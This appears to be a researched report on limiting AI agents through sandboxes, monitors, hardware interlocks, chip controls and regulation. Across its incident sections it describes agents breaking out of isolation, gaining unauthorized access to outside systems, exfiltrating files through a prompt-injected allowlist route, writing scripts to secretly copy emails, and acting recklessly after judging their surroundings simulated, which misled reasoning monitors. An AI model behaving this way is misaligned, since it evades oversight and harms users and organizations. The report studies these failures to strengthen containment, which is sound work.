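Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of its permission requests. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them, and says the problem appeared within weeks.

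The approval rate alone does not show how often users made a mistake. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 70 of them harmful, and users approve 93 per cent. They may have refused exactly the 70 harmful requests, or they may have approved all 70 and refused 70 harmless ones. To count the mistakes, somebody has to judge a sample of the requests without knowing what the users decided.

Anthropic's other usage data are also ambiguous. Experienced users let the agent act without asking permission roughly twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. They may have become careless, or they may have found that watching the whole job works better than checking each step. Watching works only if the user notices when the agent goes off course, which Anthropic expects to become harder as agents write more complicated commands.

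The sandbox cut the number of permission requests by 84 per cent. This measures interruptions, not accidents, but it could make approval rates more informative. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests were harmful before the sandbox was added, and that it removed only harmless ones. Of the 160 that remain, 12.5 per cent are harmful, up from 2 per cent. If users still approved 93 per cent, they would refuse only about 11 requests and so approve at least 9 harmful ones. An unchanged approval rate would therefore be evidence of inattention. Anthropic reports only one approval rate, so readers cannot compare the rates with and without the sandbox.

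The company has since handed many approvals to Auto Mode, the monitor that the *Tether* researchers also tested. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83 per cent of overreaching actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. In the *Tether* tests it blocked 9.7 per cent of harmless runs, which looks much worse. But a run contains many commands. If each has an independent 0.4 per cent chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block in a run of 25 commands is

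1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 per cent. The two results may therefore be compatible, although the tests used different tasks.

Auto Mode misses about 17 per cent of overreaching actions, and Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox rather than in place of one. The number of misses also depends on how often the agent overreaches. If an agent learned to take shortcuts and its overreaching actions rose from 10 a week to 50, the expected number of misses would rise from 1.7 a week to 8.5, even if Auto Mode stayed just as accurate.

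### How the limits failed

The widely used isolation software in Anthropic's products held, but parts the company wrote itself failed. Outsiders have attacked and repaired the standard software for years, while Anthropic's additions had received much less scrutiny. The additions also had a harder job than separating one program from another, because they had to decide which exceptions a particular product needed.

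In one group of failures, the permission prompt worked but came too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported flaws that let a project folder affect Claude Code before the user had said whether to trust the folder. This breaks Anderson's condition that the system must invoke the check every time. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes a project's settings.

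Another failure involved Cowork's allowlist of network destinations, which had to include Anthropic's own online service because Cowork cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead the agent to send other files to an attacker's account on that service. The software let the files through because their destination was on the list. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

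The company concluded that permitting an agent to reach a destination also permits everything the agent can do there. Stix and colleagues independently reach a similar conclusion, and advise developers to consider every action a resource could enable before applying least privilege. If the shop allowed its agent to contact the bank's website to issue refunds, the agent could also use any other function there, such as adding a new payee. Anthropic fixed this problem by checking whose account each request used as well as where it went.

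An allowlist can also become more permissive without anybody editing it. The bank could add a function to its website, and the agent could use it immediately. Anthropic warns that a tool hosted elsewhere can change at any time after a user approves it, whereas a user can inspect a locally installed tool and keep the same version. A shop that relied on the list would have to review what each destination offers as well as the list itself.

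In a February 2026 security exercise, training did not stop Claude Code from sending secret access keys to an outside address. A researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving the agent instructions that included this step, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, neither the trained model nor its classifiers flagged them as suspicious. A limit on the files the agent could read or the addresses it could contact would have blocked the transfer regardless of who gave the instructions.

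These 25 attempts repeated one request, so they don't show how often Claude would obey similar requests. But they do show that the measured risk depends heavily on the choice of test. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark of malicious instructions succeeded in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts and 5 to 6 per cent of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. A customer who saw only the benchmark could easily have underestimated the danger from instructions that a user passes on.

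Stronger isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies run security software that monitors the programs on employees' computers, but this software cannot inspect what the agent does inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as one closed program. Anthropic lets administrators collect records afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. For an agent that learns, the delay could hide a gradual change in behaviour that never breaks a rule, such as the rise in the shop's daily refunds.

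### Checks that nobody has tested

Other evidence suggests Anthropic's account leaves out some weaknesses in how organizations manage their limits. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to model a typical AI laboratory whose staff use coding agents. The model combines practices from several companies, so its findings do not describe any one of them.

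In this reconstruction, the laboratory sandboxes its most autonomous agents or uses automated classifiers to block risky actions, but it has not evaluated either control against its own list of ways an agent could cause serious harm. The controls may work well, but including them in a safety document does not show that they do.

Readers could easily overestimate such testing. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), one of the study's main sources, Anthropic revised the document to clarify that its simulated attacks had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

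Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents describe sandboxes, command allowlists and access controls, but do not name anyone responsible for writing the rules these controls enforce. The documents name an officer who can approve a model for temporary internal use before a full audit, but no one with matching authority to restrict its use. The companies may have such people. If they don't, exceptions could accumulate even while each control enforces its rules correctly.

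The study describes how this might happen over several months. Staff grant exceptions that each seem reasonable, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more of the agent's code in the same amount of time. These changes have common causes, such as pressure to work faster, so they weaken several checks at once. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes. The chance that all three miss the same change is

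0.1³ = 0.001

If each check weakens until it misses 20 per cent, the chance becomes

0.2³ = 0.008

The overall failure rate is eight times as high, although each check has only become twice as bad.

Two other paths in the study involve changes to the agent. In the first, a company can switch to a new model overnight while its monitors are still set for the old one. In the second, as an agent writes more of a company's code, tests and documentation, it reads more of its own work when it starts the next task. Its habits can then become part of the standard by which people and monitors judge its work. This second path is a form of learning after deployment that needs no retraining or memory system.

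Monitoring may also come too late. In the documents that give a figure, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent making one tool call every ten seconds could make another 180 calls in that time.

Carlucci and colleagues inferred these paths from documents rather than observing them in a company. They recommend that laboratories measure them, for example by recording the number and age of exceptions to sandbox rules and the delay between an alert and a response. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which suggests that controls can be absent where a company needs them.

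Customers who build their own agents often have to supply the sandbox themselves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. All four let customers restrict tools, but only OpenAI offered a complete sandbox on its own platform. The others mainly gave guidance. Anthropic's experience suggests that customer-built sandboxes are a weak point, because they will include the kind of custom parts that failed in Anthropic's own products.

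The distinction is not absolute. Ansari also records a limited environment for running code on Google's platform, and Anthropic has published the software behind Claude Code's sandbox for others to use. Most of the documentation dates from May 2026, so the products may have changed since. The survey measures whether a control is available, not whether it works. Ansari rates 15 of 20 controls as currently deployable, which requires only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology.

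Ansari's ratings are lower when an adversary can retrain the model, and the survey rates sandboxing as inadequate if that adversary is highly capable. But that rating assumes that enforcement depends on the model, and Ansari notes that controls outside the model may survive. A customer whose agent learns in use therefore has reason to find out which parts of a "sandbox" are coded limits and which are classifiers or instructions.

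### The incidents of 2026

Several agents crossed their intended boundaries in 2026, mostly while developers were testing them.

- In July, OpenAI agents in internal cybersecurity tests got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.
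- The UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, a secondhand report.
- In November, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reported that an internal OpenAI research model had tried to reach the internet from its sandbox with software it had written itself.
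- On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing emails secretly to an unauthorized recipient but had not run them, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports.

TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion article by a manager at a security company, separates cases in which agents broke through isolation from cases in which configuration errors left a way out. The Hugging Face breach shows that agents can defeat a coded limit. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told they had no internet access, but the limit that should have blocked it was missing.

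Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. It has since tightened its test environments and monitoring, and set requirements for outside partners that run such tests. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, with access to staff and records for an initial eight weeks.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An early account of an incident can therefore be wrong about the cause even when the developer publishes it in good faith.

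OpenAI suspects that the behaviour seen with the email scripts came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. If so, trying to strengthen one kind of restraint weakened another.

### Failure rates and uneventful runs

These incidents show that limits fail in practice, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, which companies rarely publish. Anthropic does give figures, and they show how much the rate depends on which runs are counted.

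The company found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 records. The company later found a fourth incident, with one run, in records that the first search had missed. It then searched a collection of about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. Seven runs in 481 million records is about one in 69 million.

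The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first, though both cover almost the same events. Neither rate measures how often an agent fails in use. The larger collection includes many ordinary tests and training runs in which a model probably had neither the means nor a reason to attack anyone. It also includes records from subsidiary agents, so one run can appear several times. A more useful rate would count only runs in which the agent had an open connection and a task that tempted it to go beyond what it was allowed to do.

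The UK AI Security Institute's result is more useful here because it includes the number of runs. Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2 per cent. If the runs were a random sample of similar tests, the true rate would probably be between about 4 and 15 per cent. That rate applies to those tests, not to ordinary customers' work.

Failures can also go unnoticed for days or months. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, and the company found it in August. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, six days after the breach at Hugging Face had ended. A company that knows of no failures may still have had some, especially if nobody has searched its records.

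The records contain even less evidence about learning after deployment, because they mostly cover models under test, not agents that had changed through months of work with customers. The closest evidence in Anthropic's account is a warning about persistent attacks, in which instructions hidden in an agent's memory, notes or working folder load again each time the agent starts. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents keep more material between sessions. A sandbox can limit what the agent does with such instructions, but it does not remove them.

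### From a test to the world outside

Before release, developers usually test an agent in a controlled environment. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, ask what such a test can show about the agent in real use. They use "sandbox" more broadly than programmers do, to include simulators and supervised trials, and they treat each one as an experiment with a boundary. Their description of the experiment has eight parts:

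S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

In a test of the shop's refund agent, U is the version of the agent under test and E is the environment, such as simulated customers and a copy of the order system. B is the boundary that keeps the agent away from the real bank, and C is the inputs that the testers can vary, such as customers' messages. M records what happens, I lets somebody stop the test, and A is the saved evidence. R is the risk that remains, including anything the test did not represent, which might include a year of real customers' ratings.

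Singh and colleagues then list six kinds of assumption that connect the test to a claim about deployment. For the refund agent, they lead to questions like these:

- Fidelity: do the simulated customers behave like real ones?
- Coverage: did the test include the kinds of request that could cause harm?
- Observability: would the records have shown a baseless refund?
- Containment: did the agent stay inside the boundary?
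- Transfer: is there evidence that results from the test carry over to the shop?
- Governance: did somebody approve the test and keep its records?

A claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. Suppose a reviewer scores the test from 0 to 3 on each of the six kinds. It gets 0 on coverage, because no simulated customer asked for a baseless refund, and 3 on everything else. The average is 2.5, but the test does not support the claim that the agent refuses baseless refunds. It could still support a narrower claim, such as that the agent handles ordinary requests correctly.

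Singh and colleagues developed their framework mainly for robots and industrial machinery. Their opening example is a robot that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object, because the simulation simplified how its gripper bends. Testing language model agents has an added difficulty, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested.

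Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the original incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result does not show how often they would do the same on the real internet.

It also doesn't show that they would be harmless there. In the original incident, Mythos 5 also wrongly stated that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem because none of them combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had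 no permitted solution.

The same investigation tested the monitors. Auto Mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Tests that used only honest or accurate reasoning would have overestimated how well these monitors work.

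A coded network limit does not depend on whether the model thinks it is in a test, so evidence for the limit can carry over to deployment more easily, provided that the deployed system has the same limit and connections. Anthropic's incidents show why somebody has to check this for each installation. The testers believed that their environment was isolated, but it was not, so evidence about a correctly isolated environment would not have applied to it.

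Evidence about trained restraint is harder to apply to a system that keeps learning, because it covers only the version tested. If an agent keeps notes and scripts in its working folder, a test that starts with an empty folder shows only how the agent behaves before it has saved any.

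## Engineering evidence on hardware limits

Engineers tried replacing physical safety devices with software long before software agents existed. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares it with an older model, the Therac-20, which had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits to monitor its electron beam. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, moved much of this work to software in the Therac-25 and left out some of the hardware.

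### One software error in two machines

Both machines could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. In two of the accidents, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the operator entered the treatment and then corrected the entry within about 8 seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software missed the correction, so it set one part of the machine for the old entry and another for the new one. AECL later reproduced the fault and measured about 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

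The Therac-20 contained the same error. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class started, then ran normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist found that students were triggering the bug by editing entries in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt because the protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on.

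This isn't a controlled experiment, because the machines differed in other ways, and Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any single cause. But it shows an independent limit working against behaviour that nobody had tested. The circuits checked the beam, so the sequence of keystrokes didn't matter. An agent that keeps learning is like a new class of students, because it can send commands to the machine in sequences that earlier versions never used.

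In its safety analysis, AECL had estimated the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, but it had left out programming errors. Experience did not reveal the danger either. An official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, noted that the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident.

The repairs included a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software does. The previous shutdown needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The FDA also demanded an interlock on the turntable that positions equipment in the beam. Even a limit independent of the software needed a working sensor. Leveson and Turner explain that the original radiation sensors had saturated during the overdoses and indicated a low dose.

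In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, Leveson (2017) finds that engineers still replace hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controls the hardware interlocks they keep. A hardware interlock fails Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor if the software it is meant to constrain can switch it off.

### What a device can measure

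Physical limits work on quantities that a sensor or circuit can detect. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Quantity | Example of a limit | What the device cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A breaker cuts the supply above 10 kilowatts | Whether the chips are training an AI model or simulating the climate |
| Motion | A switch stops a robot arm at the edge of its work area | Whether the arm is packing the right order |
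| Force | A clutch slips above 100 newtons | Whether the arm is pressing on a box or a hand |
| Memory access | A circuit refuses writes outside a program's own area | Whether a note inside that area is true |
| Network traffic | A link carries at most 1 megabyte a second | Whether a message is an invoice or a threat |
| Connected chips | Only a fixed group of chips can exchange data at full speed | What the group is computing |

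The last column matters because two uses of a machine can be physically identical. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for security flaws, where the chip performs the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. *Resourced Authority* (2026) therefore has people and institutions outside the chip decide whether harm occurred.

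As with the shop's confidential-file rule, a stricter limit can sometimes remove the need to judge what an action means. If an arm's clutch slips at a force too weak to injure a hand, there is no need to distinguish a hand from a box, but the arm can no longer press hard on boxes either.

### A cap on network traffic

A limit on network speed protects large files much better than small ones. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, and the only connection out of the building carries 1 megabyte, or 10⁶ bytes, a second. Copying the weights would take

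10¹² / 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

That gives staff more than a week to notice an unexplained transfer and disconnect the line. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the transfer to 2.9 days. A daily cap on outgoing data would also help. If the shop's agent normally sends 1 gigabyte a day and the hardware blocks anything beyond 5 gigabytes a day, the uncompressed weights would take 200 days to copy.

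The same line can carry

86,400 seconds × 1 megabyte = 86.4 gigabytes a day

At about six bytes a word, the cap allows more than 14 billion words of English a day, or roughly a long novel every second. It therefore hardly restricts what the system can send. A baseless refund request or an instruction to delete a database might need only a few hundred bytes.

What an agent learns after deployment may also take up little storage. Ten megabytes could hold a large collection of notes and scripts, and would take ten seconds to send out at one megabyte per second. A cap on outbound traffic that protects the original weights may therefore do little to stop the spread of what the agent has added to its memory or tools.

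### One-way links and isolated processors

A one-way link, or data diode, sends information in only one direction. A common design puts a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no path for a return signal. Companies sell these devices, and power stations and military networks use them.

A factory can use a one-way link to send readings from a robot to an outside office, while nobody in the office can send the robot a command. If the link is reversed, a model can receive data but cannot send anything out through it. This would completely protect the model's weights if there were no other way out, but a customer service agent could never answer a customer. The link also does not stop the model from learning, because the model can still change its behaviour in response to the data it receives.

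Processor makers have built a different kind of isolation into ordinary chips, called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report of which software it has started. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has such an environment, with secret keys fused into it at the factory.

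These environments mainly protect a program from its surroundings, but containing an AI system requires the opposite. They could still protect a monitor from the agent it watches. Their security record is mixed, as researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from Intel's SGX, one of the best-known designs. Ansari also reports that the versions on AI chips did not yet cover work spread over several chips, although training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands.

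An attestation can confirm that the approved model started, but not what notes the agent wrote later, unless the measurement includes those notes. If it does, every new note changes the result, and someone has to approve the new version.

### Guillotine

A hypervisor is software that divides one computer among several systems and controls what each can access. It normally shares a processor with those systems, and traces of its activity can leak to them. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes running dangerous AI models under a hypervisor that has its own processor cores and memory. The cores that run the model have no wires to that memory.

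Suppose the model wants to send a message over the network.

1. It writes the request in a small area of memory that both sides can reach, then signals a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request. A separate circuit limits the rate of such signals, so that the model cannot overwhelm it.
3. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor core operates the network device itself and puts any reply in the shared area.

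This design is a reference monitor with physical separation. The hypervisor can also pause the model's cores, read their memory, and lock that memory so that the model cannot create new machine code. Mickens and colleagues also want the hardware to stop a model from altering its own weights. The model could then no longer learn by changing its weights, but it could still learn by saving notes, because notes are ordinary data.

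The design has six levels of isolation. At the first level, the model works normally under supervision. The next two restrict its connections and then cut them all, while staff can still examine its memory. The fourth turns off the power and physically disconnects the cables. The fifth damages the cables so that somebody has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the equipment, for instance by flooding the building.

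Seven administrators vote on how tightly the model is restricted. Loosening the restrictions takes five votes, and tightening them takes three. A model that misled four administrators could neither get the restrictions loosened nor stop the other three from tightening them. If each administrator had an independent 20 per cent chance of being misled, the chance that at least five were misled would be about 0.5 per cent. The chance could be higher, because one persuasive message might mislead several administrators at once.

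Mickens and colleagues describe no prototype and report no tests. They propose mathematically verifying the hypervisor's code, and cite existing hypervisors as evidence that this is possible. Detecting when a model is misbehaving is a harder problem, which they leave to a separate component. If that detector misses a harmful message, the hardware will deliver the message even when it works as designed.

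### Slowing a chip or cutting its power

An emergency power cut-off is the simplest hardware limit and among the oldest. It works without any understanding of the software, but somebody or something has to trigger it. Guillotine's control console and hypervisor regularly exchange a signal called a heartbeat, and if either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline. A broken cable therefore causes an unnecessary shutdown rather than leaving the model running unsupervised.

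Cutting power to a machine is safe only if the machine is safe without it. A robot arm may need a brake that engages when the current stops, so that the arm doesn't drop its load. An aircraft needs a backup controller instead of a power cut. Cutting power also doesn't erase what the system has saved. If a shop turns its refund agent off and on again, the agent will have the same notes and behave the same way.

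Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a complete shutdown also stops everything else on the chip. They propose circuits that slow AI work by restricting the chip's fast memory, such as by making part of it unavailable or delaying each access. Cutting one of these memory resources to an eighth reduced AI performance by up to 80 per cent, while most other kinds of program slowed down far less.

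At a fifth of normal speed, an hour's computation takes five hours, which gives staff more time to investigate but doesn't make the result less harmful. The researchers tested the circuits in a detailed simulation of an Nvidia chip, not on a physical one. They leave open how to detect when throttling is needed, and assume that neither the AI nor an attacker can alter the hardware.

### Location checks, licences and usage limits

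Other proposals would build limits into AI chips so that governments could enforce export rules or agreements about large training runs. Ansari reviewed the published designs and rated how ready they were.

| Mechanism | What exists already | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a chip from signal delays | Chips that can sign a reply, such as the H100 | Near-term |
| Counting a chip's operations | Performance counters, built for debugging | Needs research and development |
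| Off-switches inside the chip | Circuit designs | Needs research and development |
| Disabling a chip remotely by withholding a licence | Commercial licences that unlock processor features | Needs research; politically speculative |
| Built-in limits on traffic between chips | Fast links between chips, without the limit | Speculative |

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

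4 × 300 / 2 = 600 kilometres away

A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, could not respond in less than about 17 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, so a late response justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. The check also assumes that the signing key is still inside the chip. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a demonstration on H100 chips succeeded. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

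Licences would limit how long or how much a chip can work. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari summarizes, a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a one-day job would take 100 days. The chip can check the licence without a network connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block keeps an allowance that shrinks with use, and it disables part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up

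10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

of the transistors on an H100.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more adaptable system called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). A second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and both are inside an enclosure that wipes their secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The processor could report how much computation a training run used or refuse to run a job without a licence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding the system to existing equipment or adapting a network card. FlexHEG is still a design, and its inventors expect that high physical security could take several years to achieve and early versions may have to compromise.

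RAND has also proposed limiting fast communication to an approved group of chips, to prevent anyone from assembling a cluster large enough to train a leading model. Ansari doubts that this would work for long, because companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

These mechanisms would affect some kinds of learning more than others. A tight usage allowance could prevent the retraining of a large model, which takes a lot of computation. But a system can also learn by writing notes, such as a note that refunds please customers. This takes so little computation that a chip with enough allowance left to serve customers could still do it.

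### Objections and replies

Physical tampering is a greater risk when the person who has the hardware wants to break the limit. A shop that fits an interlock to its own robot has no reason to remove it, and the robot's software cannot open the case, although it might persuade a technician to do so. A smuggler who owns a chip has the motive and the time to take it apart. Ansari argues that governments don't need unbreakable hardware. It may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as with nuclear inspections. That would not be enough for an interlock that prevents injuries, because the evidence would come too late to prevent them.

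Many of these hardware limits contain software, which can have errors. A mistake in a security block could stop a legitimate customer's chip. Engineers can correct firmware, the software built into a device, with an update, but someone could also use an update to change the limit. A rule fixed in the circuit avoids that danger, but correcting a mistake in it means replacing the chip. Fixing the rule in the circuit was an easy choice for the one-pulse circuit on the Therac-25, which compared a reading with a fixed threshold, but the choice is harder for a chip that has to recognize a forbidden training run.

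Enforcing the limit in one place makes it easier to protect, but a failure there does more damage. If FlexHEG's second processor failed, it could stop every chip it controls. Embedded off-switches reduce this risk by using thousands of blocks, but they still depend on whoever issues the licences. *Resourced Authority* notes that whoever holds the signing key ultimately controls the chips, and suggests dividing the key among several parties.

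Governments could abuse the same power. A state that could disable chips abroad could threaten another country's hospitals or banks as well as its AI laboratories. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest either requiring several major states to approve each rule or using hardware that can verify claims but not block anything. Hardware that only verifies claims could not disable chips, but it would no longer limit an AI system. Ansari notes that nobody has designed a shared system of control in detail.

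Even if everyone agreed to them, these mechanisms would take years to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that fully developing them would take 18 months to four years and deploying them widely would take another four. If work began in January 2027, deployment would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips without the mechanisms would stay in use throughout the transition.

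### US law and Nvidia's location software in late 2026

Chip makers have resisted the proposals. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the location requirements in a US bill new, unproven and potentially unworkable, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

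In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The company confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling. It relies on the owner's cooperation, so it may not find chips that an owner wants to hide.

The bill, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, it would have the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced chips and make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion. It would not require new hardware, because inspections and sworn statements would also count as proof of location.

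The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, the last of the congressional leaders whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The location requirement was then close to becoming law, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

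The act would not let anyone disable a chip that was found in the wrong country. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

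## Rules that limit what a system may learn after sale

Payment checks, sandboxes and interlocks restrict what a system can do, and a regulator can also restrict what it may learn. The regulator can require the maker to freeze the system before sale, to get approval for each update, or to agree in advance on a range within which the system may change. Under the first rule, the shop's refund agent would have to stop learning by the time the shop bought it. Under the second, its developer would have to submit every new version for inspection. Under the third, an approved plan might let it learn the names of new products but not when to give refunds.

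If the agent is frozen, customers get the same version that the testers examined. The freeze has to cover memory, tools and workflow as well as weights, because agents with frozen weights have lost restraint in experiments just by collecting memories. A coded limit can enforce the freeze, for instance by giving the agent read-only storage. But a frozen agent repeats its mistakes until somebody replaces it.

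Approving each update is practical for a product that changes once or twice a year. Cursor's Composer, which at its fastest got a new version every five hours, could need

365 × 24 / 5 ≈ 1,750 approvals a year

and an agent that writes itself a note after every customer could need far more. Approving a range in advance avoids this, but the maker then has to show that every version within the range would be acceptable, which is harder than testing one.

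### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most industrial robots and many other machines with moving parts, but not aircraft, ordinary cars or military machines. It would cover the robot arm in the shop's warehouse but not the refund agent.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires an independent body to assess six categories of product. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The other four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles.

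The two learning categories cover only systems that perform a safety function. Suppose the arm learns better ways to grip parcels, while a separate scanner with fixed rules stops it whenever a person comes within a metre. Learning to grip does not put the arm in either category. If the maker replaces the scanner with a camera that keeps learning to recognise people, an independent body has to assess the camera system. Makers therefore have a reason to exclude learning from the safety function, which Anderson's design for a reference monitor also requires.

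The arm must still meet the safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make it "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This requirement limits actions, and a switch at the edge of the work area could enforce the part about movement. Another requirement limits learning directly by forbidding changes to settings or rules, by the machine or its operators, that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. No program can predict every hazardous change, but the maker can avoid the problem by storing the safety settings where the learning software cannot change them.

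The maker's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If the state of the art makes a requirement's objective unattainable, the maker only has to come as close to it as possible, so these duties don't amount to a mathematical guarantee.

Mahler (*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, 2024) asks who defines the task and movement space, since the user often chooses a robot's jobs and may later add a new arm or hand. Suppose the maker sets a maximum reach of 2 metres and the user fits a gripper that is 30 centimetres longer than the old one. If the controller still measures reach to the tip of the old gripper, the arm can reach 2.3 metres, even though the robot has learned nothing new. Mahler leaves such problems to technical standards. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the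 Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI.

The regulation also defines a "substantial modification", a change after sale that makes whoever carries it out responsible as the manufacturer. The definition excludes changes the original maker foresaw or planned. Any other change counts only if it creates or increases a danger and requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

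Gradual learning fits this definition poorly. Suppose the camera learns to overlook people in dark clothing, and retraining would correct the fault. The fault could kill somebody, but correcting it requires neither of the remedies in the definition, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. The maker's other duties still apply, but the definition does not make clear when the camera needs a new assessment.

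### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

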